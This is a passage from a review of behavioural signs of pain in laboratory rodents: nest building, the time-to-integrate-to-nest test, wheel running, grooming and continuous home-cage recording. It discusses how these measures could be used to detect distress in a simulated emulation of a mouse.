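In 2013 Jirkof and colleagues published a nest complexity score for assessing pain and distress in mice after surgery. They found that the mice's nests changed after painful surgery, but the anaesthetic used in surgery can also make nests worse.

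Researchers anaesthetised 32 male mice and put a catheter into the carotid artery, in the neck, of half of them. Across all the mice, the average nest score fell from 4.3 on the morning of the operation to 3.1 the next morning, then recovered to about 4.1 over the following three days. The operated mice built worse nests than the others (P = 0.03), but nests also got worse in the mice that had only the anaesthetic. Other researchers found that a first exposure to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane was enough to alter nest building.

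Pain relief affects nests in ways that are hard to predict. *Lidocaine and bupivacaine as part of multimodal pain management* (2021) compared local anaesthetics, paracetamol and the combination in mice that had abdominal surgery. Three hours after surgery, nests didn't differ significantly between the groups. At 6 and 12 hours, males given only local anaesthetics had better nests than males given paracetamol, alone or with local anaesthetics. If nest quality depended only on pain, adding a painkiller shouldn't have made the nests worse. Paracetamol may have had some other effect on the mice, or the difference may be partly chance.

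In *Evaluation of Cage Mate–induced Postsurgical Trauma in Mice*, Tirado-Muñiz, Spangler and colleagues (2023) found no lasting decline in nest scores. They made a 3 cm cut in the back skin of 40 female mice and gave each one a long-acting form of buprenorphine, an opioid painkiller. Ten more mice shared cages with the operated animals but had no surgery. The average nest score for all 50 mice was 3.2 before the operation and 3.7 over the two weeks after it. The painkiller may have worked well, and a skin wound may not hurt a mouse for long. Nests also tend to improve for several days after a mouse gets new material, which could hide a small decline.

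### Nests in a model of multiple sclerosis

Some researchers use nest building in pain experiments without treating it as a specific measure of pain. In *Repeated TRPA1 Blockade Reduces Nociception and Neuroinflammation in a Relapsing–Remitting Mouse Model*, Luiz, Peres and colleagues (2026) studied mice with an immune disease that resembles multiple sclerosis. The disease made the mice's paws abnormally sensitive to touch and cold. For three weeks, the researchers gave some of the mice a drug that blocks TRPA1, an ion channel involved in pain signalling.

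Near the end of the treatment, the researchers moved each mouse to its own cage for one night with 2–3 g of pressed cotton. By morning, the untreated sick mice had built much worse nests than the healthy mice, while the treated sick mice's nests were about as good as the healthy mice's. Weak or clumsy legs probably don't explain the poor nests, since the sick mice walked as far as the others in an open arena and stayed on a rotating rod as long.

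Luiz and colleagues included the nest test partly to look for spontaneous pain, but they caution that nest building also reflects motivation, general neurological function and overall wellbeing, and they don't consider it a specific measure of nociception. In their study, the drug reduced signs of inflammation in the blood and spinal cord as well as sensitivity in the paws, so the treated mice may have built better nests because they hurt less, because they felt less ill, or both.

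### A ten-minute test

A nest score takes a night or more to obtain. *The time-to-integrate-to-nest test as an indicator of wellbeing in laboratory mice* (Rock, Rodriguez and Karas, 2014) introduced a much quicker check, known as TINT. An experimenter drops a small piece of nesting material, usually a 2.5 cm square of pressed cotton, on the side of the cage away from the nest and comes back ten minutes later. The mouse passes if it has brought the square to its nest. The test covers only gathering and carrying, so a mouse can pass without being a skilled builder.

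Rock and colleagues first gave the test to healthy mice of ten strains. Pass rates differed significantly between strains, and C3H mice, which are also poor nest builders, passed least often. In a second experiment, the researchers injured the carotid artery of anaesthetised mice. Failures rose significantly, by about 60%, for two days after the operation, although every mouse had received buprenorphine. Failures were back to their earlier level by the third day.

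Because every operated mouse had the same drug, the failures could have come from the wound or the buprenorphine. The carotid catheter experiment, on 32 male mice, was designed to separate the two. The experimenters divided the mice into eight groups of four, one for each combination of surgery or anaesthesia alone, buprenorphine or saline, and crinkled paper or no nesting material. Three mice died during surgery or recovery. The day after the operation, the experimenters tested the surviving mice, gave each a dose of buprenorphine and tested them again an hour later.

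| When the mice took the test | Failures among operated mice | Failures among mice only anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|
| On the two days before | 5 of 32 tests | 4 of 32 tests |
| Three hours after waking | 13 of 15 | 5 of 16 |
| The next morning | 11 of 14 | 1 of 16 |
| An hour after buprenorphine | 11 of 14 | 7 of 16 |
| On the three days after that | 16 of 39 tests | 12 of 48 tests |

On the morning after surgery, the test distinguished the operated mice from the mice without wounds well. But buprenorphine didn't restore the behaviour in the operated mice, and after the drug was given, failures among the mice without wounds rose from 1 to 7 of 16. The simplest explanation is that the drug itself stopped some mice from gathering material. There was no comparison group at this point, so the injection or taking the test twice in one morning may also have contributed. The previous day's results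 also suggest that the drug was responsible, although the groups were too small to settle the question. Three hours after anaesthesia alone, 4 of the 8 mice given buprenorphine failed, compared with 1 of the 8 given saline.

The experiment therefore showed a decline after surgery, but not the recovery with a painkiller that researchers also look for in burrowing. The buprenorphine may have eased the operated mice's pain even though they still ignored the cotton.

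The experimenters also compared the TINT with the Mouse Grimace Scale, which rates pain from a mouse's face, for instance from narrowed eyes and bulging cheeks. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding a single underlying quantity that would account for several measures rising and falling together. One component accounted for about 69% of the variation in three measures taken on the morning after surgery. Its correlations with them, called loadings, were −0.89 for the TINT result, 0.82 for grimace scores given at the cage and 0.78 for grimace scores given later from photographs. The minus sign means that mice with more pained faces were less likely to pass the TINT.

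The agreement supports the test, but less strongly than these loadings suggest. About half the mice had just had surgery, so any two things that surgery changes would correlate, including effects of illness. One person scored both the TINT and the grimaces at the cage, and could see which mice had wounds. The people who scored the photographs didn't know which mice had wounds, but they worked from video stills that were often too poor for them to judge the whiskers or the nose.

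### Missed distress and false alarms

A mouse can be mildly ill and still pass the time-to-integrate test. *Time to Integrate to Nest Test Evaluation in a Mouse DSS-Colitis Model* (2015) used the test on mice with a chemically inflamed bowel and timed them in seconds. Mice that lacked an immune gene became sicker and took longer to fetch the nesting material. Ordinary mice showed mild signs of illness but were not significantly slower. The test also did not detect the disease earlier than a clinical examination could.

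Healthy mice sometimes fail as well. In the catheter experiment, mice failed 9 of the 64 tests (about 14%) they took before surgery. If the developers of a healthy emulated mouse tested it every day and it failed at that rate, they would get a false alarm about once a week. They could wait for several failures in a row, but would then be slower to notice real distress.

In some laboratories, the test barely works even on healthy mice. *Administration of Tramadol or Buprenorphine via the drinking water for post-operative analgesia* (2019) reports a floor effect in pilot work, where mice rarely started moving the material within ten minutes. The study instead recorded whether the mice explored the material. Practice may help, because mice fetch the material sooner after repeated exposures. For this reason, *Sleeping through anything*, a study of disturbed sleep in mice, treated the first few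 days of testing as practice.

### Restoring nests with painkillers

The best evidence that pain itself reduces nest building comes from drug experiments in which the pain is brief and controlled. Negus, Neddenriep and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Ketoprofen, Morphine, and Kappa Opioids On Pain-Related Depression of Nesting*, set out to develop a test of this kind. In such tests, researchers measure how quickly a mouse gathers scattered pieces of cotton into one place, and they commonly cause pain by injecting dilute lactic acid into the belly. *Morphine Exacerbates Experimental Colitis-Induced Depression of Nesting in Mice* (2021) reports that, in this line of work, the acid reduces nesting. Anti-inflammatory painkillers lessen this effect, as do opioids that act on the same receptor as morphine.

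The same paper describes a case in which an opioid did the opposite. Mice with an inflamed bowel nested less, and *Morphine Exacerbates Experimental Colitis-Induced Depression of Nesting in Mice* found that morphine made the decline worse. Morphine slows the gut, which may be particularly unpleasant for an animal with colitis. It can also suppress nesting directly. In *A Selective Adenylyl Cyclase 1 Inhibitor Relieves Pain Without Causing Tolerance* (2022), 3 mg of morphine per kilogram of body weight sharply reduced nesting in mice that had no painful condition. The experimental painkiller ST034307 did not reduce their nesting even at 30 mg/kg, and it restored nesting in mice given acid. This recovery is better evidence of pain relief than a result with morphine, because ST034307 had no visible effect of its own on nesting.

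Diester, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Battery for Testing Candidate Analgesics in Mice*, used acid to cause pain, which made mice stretch and grimace more and rear up and nest less. A sedative might reduce all four behaviours, but a good painkiller should reduce stretching and grimacing while increasing rearing and nesting. The researchers also measured nesting and movement without acid, to see what each drug did on its own. Developers of an emulated mouse could use the same design with a simulated drug, as long as the emulation included the receptors the drug acts on.

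### What else changes a nest

Healthy mice build less when they are warm. Researchers kept mice in groups of three at 20, 25 or 30 °C and scored their nests after 24 hours. Average scores fell as the temperature rose. Nests in the warmer cages had lower walls and were more open, which let more heat escape. A mouse that builds a flat nest at 30 °C may therefore be comfortable.

Severe cold could also hide distress, because an injured mouse may keep building if it needs a nest to stay warm. The measure should work best at temperatures cool enough that a mouse benefits from a nest but mild enough that it can manage without one.

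Nest scores also depend on the material. Most mice build better nests from crinkled paper than from pressed cotton, and even poor builders do fairly well with paper, because the long strips are nearly ready to use. Protocols for scoring paper nests call for 8–10 g per cage. In the catheter experiment, mice that had 10 g of paper built better nests than mice that had only wood bedding (P < 0.001), although the bedding was loose enough to form a cup. Mice without paper also failed the TINT somewhat more often (P = 0.049), perhaps because they had less of a nest to bring the cotton to. Cotton is better for the TINT, because an observer can easily see whether a square is gone but may not notice a few missing strips of paper.

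Cage-mates make both measures harder to interpret. In a five-week experiment on cages of five males, cages with more wounded mice had worse nests (P = 0.001). Pain from the wounds is one possible reason, but fighting mice may also have wrecked their nests or been too stressed to build. In Tirado-Muñiz and colleagues' experiment, pairs had better nests after surgery than mice living alone, and they passed about 90% of their TINTs, compared with 40–50% for single mice. The researchers took this as a sign that company is good for mice after surgery, but pairs may also have done better because either mouse could fetch the cotton and build the nest. An earlier experiment found no difference in the TINT between mice housed singly and in groups.

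Time of day affects the results too. Observers get the most consistent nest scores seven to nine hours after the lights come on, when the mice are asleep, because active mice may trample their nest walls. The TINT works best within three hours of lights on, while mice are still working on their nests. In the middle of the day, a healthy mouse might fail the test because it is asleep.

Rats build nests too, but their early experience may matter more. *Post craniotomy pain management in Copenhagen rat by intraperitoneal or oral dosage* (2023) describes nest building as something rats learn when they have material from birth. The rats in that experiment were used to nesting material, and four days after skull surgery, those given the opioid tramadol had better nests than either control group. An emulated rat would inherit its original's experience. If the original had grown up without nesting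 material, the emulation might build poor nests even when it was well, and its developers could mistake this for distress.

### Why a virtual mouse would need to feel cold

An emulated mouse that couldn't feel cold would lack one of the main reasons mice build nests, however many nesting fibres it had. It might still build a little for cover or out of habit, but probably too little for observers to detect a decline.

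A simple model shows what the habitat would have to simulate. An animal loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its body temperature and the air temperature, divided by the insulation around it:

heat loss = (body temperature − air temperature) ÷ insulation

This leaves out evaporation and changes in blood flow, but it shows why a mouse has an incentive to build. A mouse's body is at about 37 °C, which is 17 degrees warmer than air at 20 °C but only 7 degrees warmer than air at 30 °C. With the same insulation, the mouse therefore loses heat about 2.4 times as fast at 20 °C. To reduce that loss to what it would be at 30 °C without a nest, it needs a nest that makes its total insulation about 2.4 times as great.

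The simulation would have to calculate this heat loss, pass it to the emulated brain as signals from the skin and body core, and reduce it as the walls went up. If the fibres looked right but didn't hold in heat, building would never make the mouse warmer. It might then give up or build without stopping, and neither behaviour would show how it felt. The insulation could be estimated roughly from the height and thickness of the walls, which should be much easier to compute than the movement of every fibre.

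There is also a welfare problem, because the developers would be deliberately keeping a mouse in a place that felt cool. Living mice already feel cool at normal laboratory temperatures, and nesting material lets them warm themselves. An emulated mouse should have enough material to get warm, both for its own sake and because a mouse that can't get warm may be distressed by the habitat itself.

Before using nests to look for distress, developers could run a healthy copy of the mouse at 20, 25 and 30 °C. Of these temperatures, living mice build their best nests at 20 °C. If the copy built equally poor nests at all three, the developers would first need to fix the simulated heat, the fibres or the emulation.

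## Wheel running

Wheel running can be measured with a wheel and a counter, without gravel or nesting material. In *Implementation of automated behavior metrics to evaluate voluntary wheel running effects*, a study of arthritic mice, a magnet on the wheel closed a switch once per turn and a computer counted the turns. The wheel was 11.5 cm across, so each turn was about 36 cm of running. Researchers compare an injured animal's running distance with its own baseline and with the distances uninjured animals run.

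Some laboratories leave the wheel in the home cage permanently and record the distance each night, because rats and mice hardly run by day. Others provide a wheel for only an hour or two during the day. Rodents find running rewarding, so with limited access they will run even when they normally rest. *The search for translational pain outcomes to refine analgesic development* (González-Cano, Montilla-García and colleagues, 2020) reports that C57BL/6J mice, a common laboratory strain, run an average of about 0.5 km in one daytime hour.

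### Running with inflamed paws

In *Inflammation-induced decrease in voluntary wheel running in mice*, Cobos, Ghasemlou and colleagues (2012) gave mice an hour on a wheel before and after injecting CFA into their hind paws. They had to inflame both paws, because mice with one inflamed paw ran as far as usual. Running fell most 24 hours after the injection and recovered by the third day, when the mice could again put weight on the inflamed limbs. Their paws stayed abnormally sensitive to von Frey filaments for much longer.

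Six drugs restored running, and higher doses restored more of it. Four were anti-inflammatory painkillers (ibuprofen, naproxen, diclofenac and celecoxib), one was the steroid prednisolone, and one was morphine. The doses were much lower than those in most rodent experiments. The largest morphine dose, 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, was a sixth of the dose that sharply reduced nesting in healthy mice.

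The doses that restored running did not make the paws less sensitive to touch, so a filament test would not have detected the benefit. Cobos and colleagues concluded that running reflects the animal's overall level of pain more closely than touch sensitivity does. The morphine result best supports this, since the other five drugs also reduce swelling.

In *Home cage wheel running is an objective and clinically relevant method* (2016), Kandasamy, Calsbeek and Morgan kept a wheel in each rat's home cage and inflamed the right hind paw with an injection of CFA. Both sexes almost stopped running for two days, then gradually returned to baseline within 12 days, but their withdrawal thresholds stayed low throughout testing.

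Kandasamy and colleagues noticed that running tended to fall more in females. This may depend on whether researchers measure the fall in metres or as a percentage of baseline. In the 2026 paper *Repeated Tetrahydrocannabinol Injections Induce Tolerance but Do Not Disrupt Ongoing Behaviour*, healthy male rats ran about 30% as far as females. On the night after CFA, males ran 15% of their baseline distance and females 22%, a difference that chance could explain. If a female normally ran 1,000 m and a male 300 m, the female would lose about 780 m and the male about 255 m, even though the female lost a slightly smaller share of her baseline.

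The length of the recording may explain why Cobos and colleagues had to inflame both paws. In *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions*, Pitzer, Kuner and Tappe-Theodor (2016) recorded six mice per group continuously for ten days and found that one inflamed paw reduced running for about three days. They suggest that a one-hour test can miss a change that appears over a whole night.

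Their experiment also shows how a short baseline can mislead. They recorded baseline running for only 24 hours, and the control mice then ran further each day until about the sixth day. An injured mouse could therefore have matched its own baseline while still running less than it would have without the injury. Developers of an emulated mouse would need to let it use the wheel for about a week before recording a baseline, or compare it with an uninjured copy.

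| Experiment | Injury and access to the wheel | Running | Sensitivity of the paw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobos and colleagues, mice | CFA in both paws; 1 hour | Lowest after 1 day, recovered by day 3 | Lasted considerably longer |
| Pitzer and colleagues, mice | CFA in one paw; continuous | Reduced for about 3 days | Lasted at least 9 days |
| Kandasamy and colleagues, rats | CFA in one paw; continuous | Almost stopped for 2 days, recovered within 12 | Lasted throughout testing |

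### Running with a damaged nerve

In *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors*, Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues (2017) reached a much less favourable conclusion about wheel running as a sign of pain. They tested male C57BL/6J mice for two hours around midday, after excluding the 10% that ran less than 200 m at baseline. CFA in one paw had no effect on running. CFA in both paws reduced running the next day. By day 7 these mice ran as far as controls, although their paws stayed sensitive until day 9.

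Sheahan and colleagues tested mice with spared nerve injuries repeatedly between 5 and 41 days after surgery. Each time, the mice ran about as far as those that had a sham operation, in which the surgeon opened the skin but left the nerve alone. The injured paw remained abnormally sensitive for at least 40 days. With 12 to 18 mice per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a small reduction in running but should have detected a large and lasting one.

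Testing by day probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same laboratory had earlier found no effect of nerve injury in mice given a wheel for either 2 or 12 hours a night. Results from other laboratories conflict. In *Suppression of active phase voluntary wheel running in male rats* (2020), rats with a constricted sciatic nerve ran less far and more slowly at night for all seven weeks of the experiment. *Characterization of a rat model of bortezomib‐induced painful neuropathy* reports no significant change in running among rats with nerve damage from a cancer drug, although their paws were hypersensitive.

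Researchers even disagree about what one of these experiments found. Sheahan and colleagues cite a second 2016 study by Pitzer's group as showing that spared nerve injury reduced mice's running in the home cage, but only at night, while González-Cano and colleagues cite it as showing no reduction.

### Little pain or an insensitive measure

An animal that runs normally on a hypersensitive paw may be in little spontaneous pain. Or it may be in pain but still run normally, because it hides the pain or wants to run enough to put up with it. Sheahan and colleagues suggest that spontaneous pain in mice may be either brief or well hidden, and that mice may not experience pain as the complex sensory and emotional state it is in people.

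There is some independent evidence that the spontaneous pain of an inflamed paw is brief. Pitzer and colleagues note that rodents lift an inflamed paw spontaneously only in the first day or two after CFA. They also cite tests of conditioned place preference, in which researchers give an animal a painkiller in one chamber and an inactive injection in another. An animal in pain should come to prefer the chamber where it got relief. After CFA, researchers have found this preference only in the early phase, when running also falls. The recovery of running may therefore be a fairly accurate sign that the constant pain has eased, even though touching the paw still hurts.

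Shepherd and colleagues found that nerve-injured mice burrowed less for up to 25 days, and that gabapentin could reverse this deficit. Sheahan and colleagues' mice ran normally on a wheel after the same kind of injury. Given the burrowing deficit, many of the running mice were probably in some pain and ran anyway. However, the two studies used different groups of mice, and burrowing may simply strain an injured leg more than running does.

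A better experiment would give the same nerve-injured mice a wheel, a burrowing tube and a place-preference test. If mice that ran normally preferred the chamber where they had received a painkiller, and healthy mice did not, this would suggest that wheel running fails to detect their pain. If the injured mice had no preference, that would suggest they were in little pain, provided the dose was high enough to relieve it. Researchers could also make the wheel harder to turn. If mice had been running despite pain because running was easy and rewarding, the extra effort might reveal a deficit, which a painkiller should reduce.

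Running may also recover because the exercise itself relieves pain. González-Cano and colleagues warn that regular running can reduce hypersensitivity by activating the body's own opioids, and they recommend short wheel sessions to limit this. The evidence for such relief is mixed. Sheahan, Copits and colleagues (2015) found in *Voluntary Exercise Training* that one to four weeks of voluntary running didn't change healthy mice's pain thresholds, and that training didn't reduce the pain caused by formalin, an irritant. Exercise also can't easily explain why some animals run normally while their paws are still hypersensitive, unless it relieves spontaneous pain without changing the sensitivity.

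### Sore feet

Running presses the paws against a hard surface thousands of times a night. A rat with a sore paw might avoid the wheel for this reason but be fairly comfortable the rest of the time. Cobos and Portillo-Salido (2013), in *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, acknowledge that animals may run less simply to avoid pain caused by movement.

Grace, Strand and colleagues tested this in *Suppression of voluntary wheel running in rats* (2014). They injected CFA or formalin either into both hind paws or under the skin of the back, which left the paws unaffected. The effect on running depended on the site of the inflammation, which they took as evidence that wheel running measures pain evoked by using the hind paws. However, formalin in the paws did not reduce running, even though it made the rats lick and flinch and left their paws hypersensitive to touch.

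Pain outside the paws can evidently also reduce wheel running if it is severe enough or of the right kind. *Depression of home cage wheel running* describes rats that ran less when researchers caused migraine-like pain by irritating the membrane around the brain. Injecting acid into the abdomen also reduces running, and morphine reverses the effect. These animals had healthy paws, so sore feet can't explain why they ran less.

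A damaged leg doesn't always reduce running either. In Sheahan and colleagues' study, nerve-injured mice put less weight on the injured paw and fell off a rotating rod sooner than other mice, but they ran just as far on the wheel. An experimental painkiller made their paws less sensitive without improving their gait, which suggests that the limp came from damage to the nerves that control muscles. If an emulated mouse limped but ran its usual distance, neither observation would be enough for its developers to conclude whether it was in pain.

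Recording how the paws press on the wheel would help interpret a decline in running. If an emulated mouse stopped running and avoided putting weight on one foot, its developers should look for pain or a fault in that foot. If it stopped running but walked normally, they would have more reason to suspect a general cause, such as illness, low motivation or pain elsewhere in the body.

### Wild mice on wheels

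Wheels aren't part of a mouse's natural habitat, and some researchers have argued that running in one is a stereotypy, a repetitive behaviour with no obvious purpose that develops only in captivity. This matters for detecting pain because a mouse might continue a compulsive habit even while in distress. Heavy running could then be a sign of poor welfare instead of good health.

In *Wheel running in the wild*, Meijer and Robbers (2014) put wheels outdoors in a green urban area and in dunes closed to the public. Animals up to the size of a rat could enter and leave freely, and a camera recorded them. Over more than three years, mice accounted for 88% of the wheel running, although shrews, rats, frogs and slugs also turned the wheels. Some mice left the wheel and returned within minutes to run again. About a fifth of the mice's runs lasted more than a minute, and the longest lasted 18 minutes.

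Food had attracted the animals at first, so Meijer and Robbers stopped providing it at the urban site. Fewer animals came, but the share of visits that included running rose by 42%. Many of the mice that ran were so small that they must have been born after the food was gone.

These observations are good evidence that mice will run on a wheel without being captive and without a food reward, but captivity may still affect how much they run. Most of the wild runners were juveniles, and wild mice do most of their running elsewhere, while a caged mouse has few alternatives to the wheel. In pilot work for the study of arthritic mice, larger cages delayed or prevented a stable pattern of running. An emulated mouse in a spacious virtual habitat might also use the wheel less, which would leave less running for pain to suppress.

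### A virtual wheel

A wheel is the cheapest of the habitat objects to simulate. It is one rigid body on a hinge, so a single angle describes its position, whereas a simulated tube of gravel has to track every stone. The wheel's motion follows one equation:

*I* × (rate of change of spin) = *r* × *F* − friction

Here *I* is the wheel's resistance to changes in spin, *r* is its radius and *F* is the force with which the paws push along its surface. The simulation already has to calculate contact between the paws and the ground for walking, and the wheel needs the same calculation on a curved, moving surface. If the paws slip or sink into the surface, the mouse may stop running because of faulty physics. The contact also has to produce realistic signals from the skin, muscles and joints, or an injured paw could not affect the mouse's running.

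Research on living mice gives some guidance on the wheel's design. According to *Voluntary wheel running*, a review of methods, most studies use upright wheels about 12 to 13 cm across, but mice prefer a 17.5 cm wheel to a 13 cm one and mesh to metal rods. The wheel should turn easily but have enough friction that it doesn't keep spinning and adding distance to the counter after the mouse gets off. Software could avoid this error by counting only the turns made while the mouse is running.

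Giving an emulated mouse a motive to run is harder than giving it a wheel. The mouse would need working copies of the brain circuits that make running rewarding, and even those might not be enough. About one in ten of Sheahan and colleagues' mice hardly ran even before injury, and an emulation of one of those mice would probably stay off the wheel whether or not it was in pain.

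## Grooming, daily activity and the light cycle

Grooming requires no wheel or other object in the habitat, because a rodent cleans its fur with its tongue, teeth and paws. However, it is harder to interpret than running or burrowing, because pain can reduce or increase it.

### Grooming less and grooming more

Mice in pain tend to do less general grooming. The University of Michigan's *Pain Assessment in Mice* (2025) lists reduced grooming as a sign of pain, along with a hunched posture and reluctance to move.

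Animals tend to groom a sore spot more, and Deuis and colleagues count this as pain-like behaviour too. In the formalin test, researchers inject the irritant into a paw and time how long the animal licks it. After an injury to the infraorbital nerve, which serves the whiskers and nearby skin, they check whether the animal rubs its face more. In *Pretreatment with High Mobility Group Box-1 Monoclonal Antibody*, researchers put each mouse in a small clear chamber a week after the injury and timed how long it rubbed the injured side in ten minutes. *Detecting Abnormal Neuronal Activity in a Chronic Migraine Model* treats extra cleaning of the whole head as a sign of spontaneous pain.

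A mouse that licks a sore paw and neglects the rest of its coat might spend as long grooming as a healthy mouse, so observers need to record where the mouse grooms as well as for how long. Even both records together won't reveal every kind of pain. Mogil, Graham and colleagues (2010), in *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)*, analysed videos of mice with nerve injuries and concluded that neither paw licking nor reduced movement was a measure of neuropathic pain in mice.

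Grooming also depends on the surroundings. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019) report in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* that rodents in simple housing sometimes groom too much, which researchers have linked to boredom. An emulated mouse in a bare virtual habitat might do the same, and the extra grooming could hide a decline caused by pain.

The splash test gives every mouse the same reason to groom. In *The basolateral amygdala-anterior cingulate pathway contributes to depression-like behaviors*, researchers studying chronic pain sprayed sugar solution on each mouse's back and timed its grooming for five minutes. They interpreted less grooming as a loss of interest in self-care, a sign of a depression-like state, so the test doesn't measure pain directly.

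### The grooming transfer test

The grooming transfer test shows how well a mouse has groomed while nobody was watching. An experimenter puts a drop of harmless fluorescent oil on the mouse's forehead or neck. As the mouse grooms, it spreads the oil to its paws and ears and eventually removes it. The experimenter checks the mouse under an ultraviolet torch and gives it a score:

| Score | Where the oil still glows |
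|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly where the experimenter applied it |
| 2 | There and on the front or rear nails |
| 3 | There and on the ears, sometimes also on the nails |
| 4 | Only a trace where the experimenter applied it |
| 5 | Nowhere |

A mouse in pain should take longer to reach a high score. Licking a sore hind paw shouldn't raise the score much, because the oil is on the head. A mouse with a painful face might rub the oil off sooner, which would make it look healthier than it is.

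A mouse that has reached a score of 5 can't show further change until it gets fresh oil. In *Subcutaneous and orally self-administered high-dose carprofen shows favorable pharmacokinetic and tolerability profiles*, the experimenters applied a second drop after all the mice had reached 5. They checked the mice 2, 14, 38 and 62 hours after applying the oil.

Oliver, Thurston and Lofgren (2018), in *Using cageside measures to evaluate analgesic efficacy in mice (Mus musculus)*, validated the test together with a nest consolidation test, which measures how readily a mouse gathers nesting material into one nest. They tested males and females of two strains at baseline, after anaesthesia and painkillers without surgery, and after abdominal surgery. The operated mice received either buprenorphine, the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen, both, or saline.

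Mice given both buprenorphine and carprofen showed the fewest signs of pain, and mice given only buprenorphine did slightly worse. Those given only carprofen or salt water showed signs of pain at most of the checks. The results therefore show both a decline after surgery and an improvement with painkillers. Oliver and colleagues found both tests reliable across sexes, strains and housing conditions. However, mice given buprenorphine, with or without carprofen, lost weight even without surgery, so the drugs' own effects could complicate the results.

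*Evaluation of Analgesia Efficacy in Postoperative Mice Using Novel Cage-Side Measures* (2018), an abstract of a Labroots talk on the two tests, reports that surgery affected grooming and nesting for 48 hours but did not significantly change how much the mice moved around. Their sensitivity to von Frey filaments barely changed. The abstract also reports that carprofen reduced pain after surgery, while Oliver and colleagues describe its benefit as minimal in their paper.

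Laboratories can also measure nest consolidation as a distance. In *Behavioral and transcriptional effects of age in HbSS-BERK humanized SCD mice*, a study of sickle cell disease, researchers placed two squares of cotton 23 cm apart and returned after 90 minutes. They calculated:

consolidation = (reduction in distance ÷ original distance) × 100%

If a mouse brought the squares to within 5 cm of each other, it would score (23 − 5) ÷ 23, or about 78%. The scoring is easy to automate in a virtual habitat, where the software already tracks the position of each piece of material.

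### Grooming needs a sense of touch

An emulated mouse would need simulated skin for its grooming to be informative. Its body model would have to signal to the brain where the tongue and paws touched the fur, and where the skin was irritated or injured. Without that information, the mouse couldn't direct extra grooming to a sore paw or cheek.

Normal-looking grooming wouldn't prove that this system worked, because a ready-made routine in the body model could produce it. Developers could test the system by simulating a harmless drop of water on one side of the mouse's back. If the mouse groomed the wrong place or ignored the drop, they would have reason to distrust its grooming as a measure of pain.

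Researchers wouldn't need fluorescent oil to track grooming in an emulated mouse, because the software could record every contact between the paws and fur. A virtual version of the oil might still be useful for comparing the emulated mouse with living ones. It would have to transfer realistically from fur to paws and disappear when licked, but developers wouldn't need to simulate every hair.

### Recording a whole day

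Automated systems can record grooming and several other behaviours in the home cage all day. *Advocating for automation in animal research* (2025) points out that brief daily checks often miss subtle or occasional signs of trouble in nocturnal animals. Continuous recording can also show how a mouse divides its time and whether it becomes active at its usual hour.

Some systems track the mouse on video. Pitzer and colleagues put cages on a carbon-fibre platform that detected vibrations, and used software to classify the vibrations as walking, climbing, rearing, grooming or stillness. Other researchers implant radio transmitters that record heart rate, temperature or brain activity. Researchers can use brain recordings to distinguish sleep from quiet wakefulness, but with a camera or floor sensor they usually have to infer sleep from stillness.

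Researchers also analyse bouts, which are uninterrupted spells of one behaviour. A mouse that feeds for an hour a day might have 10 six-minute bouts or 60 one-minute bouts. If climbing to the feeder hurts, it might make fewer trips and eat for longer each time. Its total feeding time could stay the same, in which case the change would appear only in the number and length of its bouts.

Even more detailed recording may not reveal pain. Goecke, Awad and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating postoperative analgesics in mice using telemetry*, implanted radio transmitters in 28 female mice and later performed a mock embryo-transfer operation. In the mice that received no painkiller, heart rate, blood pressure, home-cage activity, eating and drinking on the day of surgery did not differ significantly from before the operation. Either the operation caused little pain or these measures did not detect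 it.

### Sixteen days of recording after injury

Urban, Scherrer and colleagues (2011) presented the best-known challenge to home-cage measures in *Behavioral indices of ongoing pain are largely unchanged in male mice*. They recorded injured and control mice continuously for 16 days, except for up to two hours of maintenance a day. Load sensors under the cages tracked each mouse's position, a light beam detected visits to the feeder, and another sensor detected licks at the water bottle.

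Some mice in the experiment had a spared nerve injury, others had two threads tied loosely around the sciatic nerve, and others had two CFA injections in one hind paw, a week apart. All three injuries made the paw hypersensitive to touch, and it still was when recording ended.

Mice with spared nerve injuries or inflamed paws moved, ate and drank as much as controls, at the same times of day and in similar bouts. Only the mice with threads around the nerve changed:

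| Measure | Mice with no surgery | Mice with threads around the nerve |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on first day of recording | 1,110 m | 605 m |
| Share of time moving, days 3–7 after injury | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Share of time inactive, days 3–7 | 59% | 67% |
| Bouts of movement per day, days 3–7 | 4,150 | 2,710 |
| Bouts of movement per day, days 13–17 | 4,183 | 3,902 |

The difference in bouts on days 13–17 could be due to chance, and much of the earlier decline may have come from the surgery itself rather than from nerve damage. Mice that had a sham operation, in which the surgeon exposed the nerve but didn't tie it, also moved less than untouched mice on the first day, and not significantly more than the injured ones. Yet their paws did not become significantly more sensitive than those of untouched mice.

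The injured mice ate and drank normally even while moving much less. This fits the idea that pain first disrupts behaviour a mouse can postpone, and only later disrupts eating. Normal feeding would therefore be weak evidence that an emulated mouse was not in pain.

Urban and colleagues also tested separate groups of mice for signs of anxiety and depression, and measured how much they dug in a cage with 5 cm of bedding. They found no consistent difference between injured and control mice. They suggested that these injuries might not cause mice the lasting pain that disrupts people's lives.

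### Why the recordings might have missed pain

This conclusion is weaker for inflamed paws because Urban and colleagues began recording two days after the second CFA injection. Pitzer and colleagues recorded mice before a single CFA injection and for three days afterwards, and found that the inflamed mice climbed less and spent more time still, especially at night. Some of these changes lasted all three days in mice that had previously lived in groups. In mice that had lived alone, the differences were smaller and mostly gone by the third day.

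Urban and colleagues may have started recording too late to catch most of this brief decline. Their mice were also exploring unfamiliar cages on the first day of recording, which temporarily increased activity in every group and might have hidden a small effect. Pitzer and colleagues instead pointed to differences in the recording system and the CFA injections. They gave one 20 µl injection, while Urban and colleagues gave two of 10 µl.

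Other evidence suggests that mice with spared nerve injuries stay in pain, so the late start doesn't explain their normal behaviour. In *Neuropeptide Y-expressing dorsal horn inhibitory interneurons gate spinal pain and itch signalling*, mice with this injury came to prefer a chamber where they had received gabapentin, which the researchers took as a sign of ongoing pain. If the researchers are right, a mouse can be in pain while its movement and feeding look normal. The same may have been true of Sheahan and colleagues' wheel-running mice.

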